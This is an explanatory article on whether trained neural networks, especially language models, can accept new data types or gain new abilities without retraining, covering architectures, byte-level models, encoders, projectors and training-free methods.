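# Whether a trained neural network can take on new data types or extend its own abilities without retraining

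## What a trained network is, and what counts as retraining

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterwards, as do the formats of the input and output. This is true of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents. Engineers have nonetheless got such models to take in images and sound, and to do tasks absent from their training, using methods that range from better prompts to direct edits of the weights. People disagree about how much these methods can do and which of them count as retraining.

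The disagreement stems from an argument that self-extending AI, meaning a system that adds to its own abilities without humans doing the work, is implausible. According to this argument, a trained network has fixed weights and fixed input and output formats, so it cannot take in a new kind of data or gain a new ability unless people retrain it. Since it depends on people for every such addition, it cannot extend itself.

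### Layers, weights and training

The simplest design is the feedforward network, which the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where each function is one layer. For each output, a layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights unchanged.

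The same textbook gives the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. The middle layer has 512 units, and the output layer has ten, one for each digit. Training sets 407,050 numbers in total, counting the connection weights and one added constant per unit. After about five rounds through 60,000 training pictures, the network correctly identified the digit in 97.0% of the test pictures.

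Gradient training starts with random values for those numbers and adjusts them step by step. A training program runs a batch of examples through the network (128 pictures at a time, in the digit case), compares the outputs with the right answers, and works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, replacing w with w − η · ∂error/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the step size. The forward pass changes no weights. The code that computes the corrections is separate from the network and does not run when the model is in ordinary use.

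Fine-tuning is further gradient training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. A variant that uses fewer computing resources freezes the model, leaving every existing weight unchanged, and trains only a small added component called an adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 512 by 512 matrix holds 262,144 weights. Two thin matrices of 512 by 4 and 4 by 512 hold 4,096 in total, less than 2% as many, and training changes only those. According to a tutorial from Monash NLP, a university research group, adapters are also practical because they are easy to roll back or combine.

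### Transformers and the generation loop

Most of today's language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the paper's English–German experiments). The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of 512 numbers in the original base design) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Part of each layer is an ordinary feedforward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The transformer adds attention, through which tokens affect one another.

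In attention, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the values according to those shares. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The weight matrices stay the same from one use to the next, but the model computes the shares afresh for each input, so the content of the input helps determine what the fixed weights do with it. This allows in-context learning, in which a model does a new task from examples or instructions in its input. The context window is the stretch of tokens that a model can handle at one time.

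Each pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the fragment "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" the highest probability, so the software around it picks "all", appends it to the input and runs the network again. This time "the" is the most probable token. The process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

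For this reason the word "feedforward" can mislead. IEEE's *Feedforward neural networks* defines a feedforward network as one in which signals travel in one direction, without cycles, and contrasts it with recurrent networks, where the outputs of one time step become inputs at the next. A transformer fits this definition during a single pass but not over a whole answer, because a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, and each pass takes in what the earlier ones produced.

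A language model gets its weights in much the same way as the digit network, but it is far larger. Llama 3.1 405B, an example Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion weights, about a million times as many as the digit network, and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. They count four stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in enormous bodies of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on questions and requests with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses of which a judge preferred one, and reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers. The last three stages change the weights of a model that can already produce text, so a typical chatbot has gone through several rounds of what one could fairly call retraining before anyone uses it.

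### New data, new abilities

Whether a network can accept a new data type is a separate question from whether it can gain a new ability. A data type, or modality, is a kind of data with its own format and structure, such as text, images, audio, molecules or motion-sensor readings. For a model to accept a new one, the data must reach its layers as vectors that those layers can use. These vectors commonly come from an encoder, a network that turns raw data of one kind into vectors for another network. A model's abilities are the tasks it can do. A text model may gain a new language without a new data type. Someone can also type motion-sensor readings into a text model as digits, but the model may or may not be able to tell walking from running.

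Eliciting an ability means bringing out something the model could already do, while adding one means enabling it to do something new. Researchers can largely tell which has happened by giving the frozen model the best available help in its prompt, such as clear instructions and a few worked examples, and seeing whether it can do the task. If it can, fine-tuning that produces the same skill has elicited it. If it cannot, but can after fine-tuning, the training probably added something.

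The test errs in both directions. A network may fail it only because nobody found the right prompt. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one may be indistinguishable by behaviour alone. They instead measure how many bits of usable information about the task pass from the examples into the weights during training. A latent ability may need very little data to surface.

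*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another probe. The experimenter fine-tunes the model for 100 steps but lets only a random fraction of the weights change. The experimenter scores the behaviour every ten steps and divides the score by the one unrestricted fine-tuning achieves. Control models of similar size, which presumably lack the behaviour, go through the same procedure. If changing a small fraction of the weights is enough to produce the behaviour in the tested model but not in the controls, the behaviour was probably there already.

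A success can mislead too. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base transformer can approximate its fine-tuned version, within a quantifiable error, from the prompt alone, assuming unlimited computation and access to the whole fine-tuning dataset. Under those conditions almost every fine-tuned skill would count as elicited, which would make the test useless. Even under realistic conditions, "best available help" is ambiguous. A prompt that contains a grammar of an unfamiliar language gives the model information it did not have, though the model already had the capacity to use a grammar. Help in the test should therefore explain the task without teaching its content.

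The number of attempts also matters. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that a language model gives some probability to a vast range of token sequences, so asking whether it could ever produce a solution is uninformative. They ask instead what it can produce within a finite budget of samples and search. If a correct solution turns up once in a hundred attempts, training that makes it turn up nearly every time counts as elicitation, however much the benchmark score rises. Li and Liu reserve "creation" for training that lets the model produce solutions that repeated sampling would not reach, for instance because search, tools or new information carried the model through a long series of improbable steps.

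*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits (parts of the network that work together to carry out a particular computation) rather than adding new ones. This finding probably holds better for short fine-tuning than for long, because the same gradient procedure, given enough data, built the circuits in the first place.

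### Six meanings of "without retraining"

Researchers use the phrase loosely. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed improvements that developers make after the initial training, among them prompting methods, tool use and software that organises the model's work. They estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. But their survey also takes in fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% of the original training. It is retraining, only not expensive retraining, and a reader who wants every weight left alone would strike it from the list. At least six different things go by the name:

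| What happens | What changes | Who does it | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the input changes | The prompt, and the intermediate results the model computes from it | A user, or software that assembles the prompt | Until the conversation ends |
| Notes or tools outside the model change | Files, databases and programs that the model can read or call | Users, developers, or the model through its own output | As long as the files exist, but the model must consult them each time |
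| A small part learns while the core stays frozen | The weights of an adapter or encoder | Usually developers, by gradient training | Yes, until someone removes the part |
| The weights change in use | Some or all of the model's weights | An automatic procedure that developers set up | Yes, if the system saves the result; later updates may damage it |
| Someone edits the weights without gradients | Selected weights | Researchers, or a language model that reads and rewrites weights (weight-space programming) | Yes, until the next change |
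| The whole model trains again | All the weights | A developer with large computers and much data | Yes; the new model replaces the old one |

A change can be useful without lasting. Worked examples in a prompt can give a model a skill immediately, but Jurafsky and Martin note that what it learned from them is lost when the conversation ends. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says the same, except for notes that the model writes for itself. Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills over a system's lifetime while keeping the earlier ones.

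The column on who does the work matters most for self-extension. A person is not strictly necessary in any row, even the last, because gradient training is a program. People decide to run it and supply the data and computers.

### The model and the system around it

The terms "model" and "system" are often used interchangeably, but the difference matters here. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 896 papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents, defines a model as trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture that uses them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and any other components. By this definition, a stored prompt or a database of documents is not part of the model, but an adapter is, because it consists of trained weights and does nothing on its own. Adding an adapter to a frozen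 model therefore changes the model, even though the original weights stay the same. An AI agent, which calls other programs and acts on the results, is a system. The European Commission classes agents as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

That weights stay fixed is itself more a custom than a law. The OECD description that Sun and colleagues build on has parameters "usually" remaining fixed after deployment. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* sets out the customary order, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, and contrasts this with a model that goes on updating while it serves users. Nothing in the mathematics of a network forbids another gradient step. Frequent updates, or different ones for each user, are expensive and technically difficult, according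 to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*

The argument against self-extending AI draws a conclusion about whole systems from the weights of a model. An agent that writes a program, saves it and calls it later may be able to do something it could not do before, even though its weights have not changed.

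## What the architecture fixes about inputs and outputs

### Shapes that have to match

The digit network from the previous section accepts only inputs of exactly 784 numbers. Its first layer multiplies the 784 pixel values by a matrix with 512 rows and 784 columns, which gives one sum for each of the 512 units in the middle layer. Each column holds the weights for one pixel. If the input has 785 numbers, the last one has no matching column, so the multiplication is undefined and the program stops with an error. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values, so a layer for it would need 240 more columns, or 122,880 untrained weights. Reusing the old columns would not help much, because the 29th value begins the second row of a picture 28 pixels wide but still belongs to the first row of a picture 32 pixels wide.

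An audio clip fits the network's input if someone cuts it to 784 samples, which last 49 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. Once the samples are scaled to the range of pixel brightness, the network produces its usual ten scores. The last step usually turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one across the ten digits, so the network can't answer "not a digit". It may well give "3" a probability of 90% for a fragment of a vowel. The arithmetic is valid, but the answer is meaningless because training fitted each column of first-layer weights to one place in a picture. Shuffling the pixels of a real digit makes the answer meaningless for the same reason.

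A trained network can't use new data if the data's shape doesn't match its first layer, or if the shape matches but its weights extract nothing useful from the numbers. The first problem is often easy to solve, since a few lines of code outside the network can crop, pad or rescale almost anything. The second depends on what the network has learned. The argument against self-extending AI conflates the two problems when it concludes from fixed formats that a trained network cannot "take in" a new kind of data.

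### What a transformer fixes

If a transformer's input has n tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, a layer receives a table of n rows and d columns and multiplies it by matrices with d rows. This works for any n up to the limit of the context window, but d is fixed. The layers can therefore take in any data that has been converted into vectors of d numbers. The restrictions on inputs and outputs are mostly at the two ends of the model, which convert data into vectors and vectors into output.

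Text enters the network through the embedding table, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B has 262,144 entries, according to NVIDIA's model card (2026). A table with that many rows and 3,840 columns, the width of the smaller Gemma 4 12B, holds about a billion numbers. The model looks up token 5,000 by reading row 5,000, so a token numbered beyond the last row has no vector.

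Images and sound usually enter a model through an encoder, but Gemma 4 12B has a simpler arrangement. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that the model cuts a recording into frames of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and uses a linear projection to turn each frame into a vector of 3,840 numbers. One second of sound is a table of 25 rows and 640 columns. Multiplying it by a 640 by 3,840 matrix gives 25 rows of 3,840 numbers, the same shape as 25 text tokens. The projection matrix has about 2.5 million weights, roughly 0.02% of the model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, another open-weight model, uses a small four-layer network to turn patches of 40 by 40 colour pixels into vectors of 4,096 numbers. These vectors would not fit Gemma's layers, which take vectors of 3,840 numbers.

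Handling the new data type took more learning than the small size of Gemma's projection suggests. Google trained the whole model from scratch with these projections in place, so all 48 layers could adapt to sound and pictures. Much of the processing that turns sound waves into language happens in those layers, after the projection.

The architecture also fixes how the model encodes position. The comparison between a query and a key doesn't depend on how far apart the two tokens are, so designers add information about position. A text token needs only its place in a sequence, while an image patch needs a row and a column, and a point in a laser scan needs three coordinates. Some position codes also limit the size of the input. For example, a learned table with 50,176 rows covers the pixels of a 224 by 224 image but has no rows for the extra pixels in a larger one.

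At the other end, the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix with d rows and one column per vocabulary item, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Anything outside the vocabulary gets no probability, so a text model cannot output a pixel directly, just as the digit network cannot output "eleven".

| Part | What it fixes | Change for a new input type | Change for a new output type |
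|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | Which tokens exist, and a vector for each | None if the data arrive as existing tokens; otherwise new rows | New rows for any new tokens, since the model reads its own output back in |
| Patch or frame projection | How many numbers make up a patch or frame | A new projection or encoder, if the data arrive raw | None |
| Position codes | How the model represents order and location | New codes, if a simple sequence hides which items are neighbours | The same |
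| Layers in between | The width d | None in shape; the weights may need to change for the model to interpret the data | None in shape; the weights may need to change for the output to be any good |
| Output layer | Which items can receive a probability | None | New columns, or a separate network that turns vectors into the new format |

A model designed for text can take in a new type of data without any new parts if the data arrive as existing tokens. Otherwise, it may need new embedding rows or a new projection or encoder, and perhaps new position codes.

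### Bytes as a universal format

A fixed format need not, in principle, shut out new data. Every computer file, whether it holds a song, a protein structure or a brain scan, is a string of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A model with a vocabulary of those 256 values has a vector for every byte it could read and a probability for every byte it could write. Formally, it can receive and emit any digital data that fit in its context window, including formats invented after its training. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calls bytes a "universal input space" for this reason. The tables are also 1,024 times smaller than Gemma's, with 256 rows instead of 262,144.

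Ordinary text models can also accept any kind of digital data in principle, because any file can be converted to text. Hexadecimal notation represents each byte as two characters, and base64, the encoding that email programs use for attachments, represents every three bytes as four characters. A user can paste any file into a chatbot in either form if it is short enough.

*Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented an architecture for inputs and outputs of nearly any shape. A small set of internal vectors (256 in the text version) supplies the queries, and the input, however long, supplies the keys and values. Many layers then process only the internal vectors, and the model produces each output from a query that describes it, such as the coordinates of a pixel. The same design handled English text, classified images, estimated motion in video and replaced one component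 of an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

The design had this generality, but no single trained network did. The text version took 768 numbers for each input element and one of the image versions took 261, so neither network could have accepted the other's data. Each was also trained separately, since a network has to learn each kind of data from examples even when its architecture suits any kind.

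Most later work on bytes concerns text and aims to remove the tokenizer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this work from CANINE and ByT5, which read raw characters or bytes, to the Byte Latent Transformer of 2024. That model groups bytes into patches of varying length and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, so it uses less computation on predictable text. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) reports that the model performed comparably to token-based models at 8 billion weights. *Byte Language Models* uses a plain transformer without built-in grouping and reports that the network learns useful local units by itself, which is roughly what a tokenizer provides. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) proposes a design that compresses the meaning of a passage while keeping the exact bytes available.

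### What the universal format costs

A typical text token covers about four bytes, so a byte model has about four times as many positions to process and, in full attention, about sixteen times as many pairs of positions to compare. Jaegle and colleagues measured the effect on a standard transformer by training versions of BERT, an early language model, and testing them on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. BERT averaged 81.1 points with tokens and 71.5 with bytes and a similar amount of computation. The byte version scored lower because the longer sequences took so much computation that the network had to shrink from 12 layers to 6 and from 110 million weights to 20 million. Their own architecture reached 81.0 on bytes with about the same computation, though with 201 million weights. It avoids most of the extra computation by comparing 2,048 bytes with 256 internal vectors just once,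 which takes about 524,000 comparisons, whereas a standard transformer makes 4.2 million in every layer.

The problem is far worse for images than for text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, or 150,528 bytes. Cutting it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, with 768 values each. In full attention, the model compares every position with every position, including itself. This takes 196² = 38,416 comparisons per layer for the patches and 150,528² ≈ 22.7 billion for the bytes, about 590,000 times as many. If positions attend only to earlier ones, both figures roughly halve and the ratio stays almost the same. The feedforward parts of the model handle each position separately, so their computation grows only 768-fold.

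Converting a patch to a vector need not lose any information, since a vector of 3,840 numbers can easily hold 768 pixel values. But the design is less flexible, because the projection works only with exactly 768 values in that arrangement.

Raw bytes also fill the context window much faster than patches or audio tokens do. A window of a million tokens holds about 5,100 such images as patches, but only six as bytes. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample takes 32,000 bytes, while Gemma 4 12B represents it with 25 tokens. A million positions therefore hold about 31 seconds of sound as raw bytes, or about 11 hours as Gemma's audio tokens.

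Reading an image as raw bytes also obscures its structure. If a file lists an image row by row, with red, green and blue values in turn, the pixel directly below a given one comes 672 bytes later in an image 224 pixels wide, and 900 bytes later in one 300 pixels wide. A patch keeps vertical neighbours together, and two-dimensional position codes distinguish rows from columns. A byte model with neither has to learn from examples that every third byte is red and that bytes far apart in the file can belong to neighbouring pixels.

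Jaegle and colleagues also measured how much such hints help. On ImageNet, a test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, their model was right 79.0% of the time with position codes that encode rows and columns, and 72.7% of the time with codes that started as random numbers and gave no information about the layout. Extra image-specific processing at the input raised the score to 82.1%. So the network learned most of what it needed about two-dimensional space from the photographs alone, though it scored about six points lower than with the row-and-column codes. The test was easier than one using raw bytes would be, because the three colour values of each pixel still arrived together and all images had the same size.

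Many files are also harder to read than this one. In a compressed image, a byte's position doesn't correspond to a fixed pixel, so a model would have to learn the equivalent of decompression before it could recognize anything in the image. A byte model can process a well-encrypted file, but no amount of training will let it interpret the contents, because the bytes look random without the key.

Designers can restore some of the structure while still using bytes. *Kairos* (Furfaro, 2026) describes a network with a single vocabulary of 290 entries (256 byte values, 3 special tokens and 31 markers) for text, images, audio, video, laser scans and control signals. The markers show where an image begins, where each row of pixels ends and where a new video frame starts. A sound sample between −1 and 1 becomes a whole number from 0 to 65,535, which two bytes can hold. A second stream of labels records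 what each byte belongs to, such as the red channel or the coarse half of a sound sample. Adding another data type would require a new conversion rule and perhaps a few more markers, so a person or a program still has to decide how to turn the data into a sequence. *Kairos* is so far only a proposed design. Furfaro checked only that networks of 1 to 15 million weights could memorise one 440-byte sentence, and notes that this does not show how the design would perform on several data types or on new data.

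### Pictures and films written as text

Generating media byte by byte is inefficient, and writing a program that produces it is often better. For example, SVG is a text-based picture format in which one line giving a circle's position, radius and colour can describe thousands of pixels. A language model can produce a picture by writing SVG for a browser to draw.

The software developer Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in this format. A comparison of four OpenAI models at three levels of effort gave a recognisable pelican and bicycle in all twelve cases. One of the four was GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's developer page for it, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text as its only output. Willison also asks models for a 3D animation, based on real map data, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps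 around New York. The two GPT-6.2 models answered with program code that produced working animations, although Willison thought that Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon had done the transformation better. GPT-6.2 Astra, running as an agent, also produced a video file at Willison's request that showed both GPT-6.2 animations on one screen.

In each case other software turns text into pixels, so the ability belongs to the whole system, not the model alone. The code is short when the picture can be described briefly with shapes, rules or existing data. A photograph of a particular face or a recording of a particular voice has no such description, so the model would have to write out the values one by one. At one byte per token, the 224 by 224 image above would take 150,528 tokens, more than the 128,000 that GPT-6 Astra can produce in one response.

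### What current models accept and produce

The leading laboratories have not adopted byte-level models. Their models accept a few data types, each through its own input pathway, and most output text.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, takes text and images, and OpenAI marks audio and video as "Not supported". It can call an image-generation tool, so an application built on it can return pictures that the model did not generate itself. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every current Claude model, including Fable 5.2, also takes text and images and outputs text. To use either company's model on a recording, a user has to convert the recording first, for instance into a transcript.

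Google's models accept more types of input. Gemini 4 Neon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but does not generate images or sound, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report on its release. Google's developer interface changelog lists one family of models for synthetic speech, another for spoken conversation, and separate models for images, music and robotics. Gemini Omni Flash probably has the widest range of any single Google model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and video with sound as the output, and presents the model as a step towards ones that can "create and edit anything from any input".

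None of these general-purpose models has a listed input type for molecules, motion-sensor readings or laser scans. This data has to reach the model as text, as an image or through a tool.

Developers choose which data types a model accepts when they design and train it, and the model's size does not determine that choice. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the 12B model and the two smallest models in the Gemma 4 family accept audio, while the larger 31B does not.

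One reason to keep models separate may be that data types compete for capacity in a shared network. Petersen (2025), in *An open-source training framework to advance multimodal AI*, reports that training a single model on many kinds of data often made it worse than specialised models, and that such models ignored essential information in some of their inputs. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built a network called 4M with Apple's support to overcome these problems. Amir Zamir, who leads the laboratory, is not yet convinced that 4M has unified what it learns from different sources, and suspects that such networks "create a little ensemble of independent models", with different weights for different problems. If so, a network can accept many data types through one set of layers and still fail to use what it has learned from one to interpret another.

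## Giving a frozen model a new kind of data

Developers choose a model's data types when they design it, but researchers have connected speech, molecules, galaxy pictures and motion-sensor readings to language models without changing the models' weights. Some methods train a connection between the new data and the model on hundreds of hours of transcribed speech, while others do no new training.

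### An encoder and a projector

The usual arrangement has two parts: an encoder that someone has already trained on the new kind of data, and a projector that converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use. The simplest projector is one matrix:

z = hW + b

Here h is a vector from the encoder, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and z is a vector with as many entries as one of the language model's token vectors. The software inserts the z vectors into the prompt where text token vectors would go, and the model's layers process them the same way. Engineers call such a vector a soft token because it takes a token's place but matches no entry in the vocabulary.

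Training the projector requires paired data, such as recordings with their transcripts. Each recording passes through the encoder, the projector and the language model. Gradient training then adjusts only W and b to raise the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript. The calculation uses the language model's weights but doesn't change them.

In 2021, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues adapted a frozen language model to take images as input in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They trained a vision encoder on captioned images while keeping the language model frozen. Later researchers froze the encoder too and trained only the connection between the two.

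Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, showed that a frozen text-only language model could transcribe speech through a simple trained connection. They joined the encoder of Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser, to the language model Gemma 2 2B through a single matrix of 768 by 2,304 weights, with a rescaling step on either side. They trained only this connection, which has about 1.8 million weights, less than 0.1% as many as the language model, on 960 hours of transcribed speech. On new recordings the system got 3.2% of words wrong, or 8.0% on a harder set. With Gemma 3 4B, the error rates were 3.0% and 7.3%, lower than the 4.1% and 8.4% of Whisper-Small with its own decoder, the part that normally writes its transcripts. The comparison favours the new connection because it was trained on the same collection of recordings that supplied the test, while Whisper-Small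 was not.

For pictures, much of the paired data may be unnecessary. The standard recipe first trains a projector on 558,000 captioned images, then trains the projector and the language model together on 665,000 further examples. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, found that 10% to 20% of the captions gave most of the benefit of the first stage. They then replaced that stage with a calculation, which they call PORTAL, that uses no captions:

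W = Vₛ · diag(σₜ/σₛ) · Vₜᵀ

Vₛ holds the 512 directions in which the image vectors vary most, and Vₜ holds the 512 in which the language model's token vectors vary most. The σ terms are the spreads along those directions. The matrix maps the image vectors' direction of greatest variation to that of the token vectors, the second to the second, and so on, and scales each to match the token vectors' spread. It does not specifically place a picture of a dog near the word "dog". After the second stage, models that started from this matrix scored between 96% and 106% of the standard recipe's score, averaged over 16 benchmarks, in seven combinations of encoder and language model.

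However, the second stage changed the language model's weights, so the result doesn't show that a frozen model can interpret pictures through a calculated projector. Even the control models, which started from a random projector, reached 82% to 100% of the standard score after the same second stage.

### Adding data types one after another

Gradient training on a new data type can destroy what a network learned about earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *LLMs Can Evolve Continually on Modality for X-Modal Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting and proposed a method, PathWeave, to avoid it. They started with a system that could answer questions about images, then added video, audio, depth maps and 3D shapes in that order. The language model stayed frozen throughout. A small transformer between the encoders and the language model condensed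 each encoder's output into a few vectors.

When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned this connecting part fully on each data type in turn, it learned the new types well, averaging 69.2. But scores on earlier types fell by about 60 points on average, and by about 80 for captioning photographs. PathWeave instead gives each data type its own adapters inside the connecting part and freezes them after training. Small trained links let the model reuse earlier adapters for a new type, and a gate sets how much each contributes. PathWeave averaged 63.7 on new types, and scores on earlier types did not fall. It trains between 0.8 and 2.4 million weights, compared with 190 million for full fine-tuning of the connecting part.

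The design prevents forgetting because the system processes photographs using only the parts it used before, and none of those parts has changed. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) applies the same principle to an embedding model, which turns inputs into vectors for search and comparison. Its adapters for audio and thermal images switch on only for those inputs. In tests, the outputs for all input types the model already handled were exactly the same as before.

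Both designs keep data types apart, so they add separate abilities more reliably than they combine them. Yu and colleagues note that their system cannot learn step by step to reason jointly across types, for instance about a sound and a depth map together. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* does not test inputs that would switch on two adapters at once.

### Learning how to add a data type

Each method so far treats a new data type as a fresh problem. İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, asked whether practice in attaching common data types makes a rare one easier to attach. Their method, SEMI, has three stages:

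1. They train one shared projector on captioned images, sounds and videos, with the encoders and the language model (Llama 3.1 8B) frozen.
2. They train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. It receives a few encoded items with their descriptions and produces a LoRA adapter that adjusts the shared projector to that kind of data.
3. For a new data type, the hypernetwork receives as few as 32 described items and produces an adapter. Ordinary gradient training on the same items then refines the projector.

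A hypernetwork trained on only a handful of encoders might memorise them. İnce and colleagues therefore multiplied the encoders' outputs by random matrices that rotate or reflect them. This changes the numbers but preserves the distances between items, so each matrix simulates a new encoder.

The researchers tested SEMI on satellite images, galaxy images, motion-sensor readings and molecules, none of which the hypernetwork had been trained on. The task was to describe each item in words. In one comparison, a projector trained from scratch needed 2,048 examples to match SEMI's result with 32, or 64 times as many. The strongest alternative, which fine-tunes the shared projector without a hypernetwork, usually needed 16 times as many examples as SEMI. SEMI's advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and for molecules, fine-tuning the shared projector overtook it at around 10,000 examples.

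Two of the four test types, satellite and galaxy pictures, are images, which the system had already trained on. İnce and colleagues classify these as new domains of a known data type, and only the sensor readings and molecules as new types. The scores count how many words and phrases a description shares with a reference text, so a system can gain points by learning the usual phrasing. They give little evidence of whether the model can reason about a molecule it describes.

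### Methods with no new training

Researchers have also tried to skip the gradient training. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) put an encoder's output straight into the prompt as worked examples. They call this In-Context Representation Learning. Their main tests used Uni-Mol, a network for molecules, as the encoder and Llama 3.1 70B as the frozen language model. The prompt contained 20 molecules with the measured value of some property, such as solubility, and the language model had to predict the values for new molecules.

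The frozen model receives each molecule's vector in one of two ways. The first method compresses the vector to 20 numbers and writes them in the prompt as digits. The second turns it into a single soft token. An untrained random matrix resizes the vector to the width of a text token's vector, and each coordinate is then shifted and rescaled so that its average and spread match those of ordinary text tokens. The calculations take about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

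Zhang and colleagues used plain text as the comparison. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. As a control, they also replaced each molecule's vector with random noise. The table gives the average size of the errors (root mean square), so lower is better. The soft-token column shows the better of two versions.

| Property predicted | SMILES text | Vector as digits | Vector as soft token | Random noise |
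|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Passage through gut cells | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Solubility (AqSolDB) | 1.92 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Toxicity | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

The soft tokens beat noise on all five tasks, so the frozen model extracted some information from an encoder it had not been trained with. But SMILES text did better than soft tokens on every task, and better than digits on four. The solubility scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1.16 means the prediction is off by a factor of about 14. Zhang and colleagues also computed the results from the best three of ten runs, which makes every method look better than it would in ordinary use.

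Another control casts more doubt on the encoder's contribution. Adding soft tokens to the SMILES text raised the correlation between predicted and true ESOL solubility from 0.465 to 0.542, but adding random noise instead raised it to 0.540. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra token gives the model more room to compute, and their maps of the model's attention show it concentrated on the SMILES text. Without a noise control, an improvement from adding encoder output to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used the information in that output.

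The method also had some success with data much further from text. With 50 categories of pictures or sounds, the soft tokens gave 12% to 18% accuracy, while random guessing would give 2% and noise gave 0.6% to 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues label the scores "top-3" accuracy. If that means the right answer was among three guesses, chance would be 6% and the result less impressive. On proteins, all the methods, including plain text, came close to random guessing in tests with 1,000 samples. The encoder's vectors for different proteins were almost identical, with a similarity near 0.99 (1 means the same direction), so the language model had little information to distinguish them.

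Training a projector did not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained small projectors to support molecule captions, using the 8-billion-weight version of Llama. The projectors could improve the captions, but their errors on ESOL were 1.21 to 1.37, higher than the 1.14 from untrained soft tokens. In a separate test, the same model correctly answered 29% of questions about molecules from SMILES text and 38% from soft tokens. MolT5, a model fine-tuned for molecules, answered 55%.

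The SMILES column shows that a language model can also use a new kind of data without an encoder when the data is written as text. This works best for data that people have long written that way. SMILES, for example, has an advantage over the hexadecimal form of a file because the model's training text already included the notation.

A third approach gives the language model no data from the picture or recording. *LLMs can see and hear without any training* (Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2025) introduced MILS, in which the language model writes a batch of candidate captions and a second model scores how well each one matches the picture. The software returns the scores to the language model, which uses them to write a better batch, and the process repeats. The paper reports a new state of the art in captioning images, video and sound without task-specific training.

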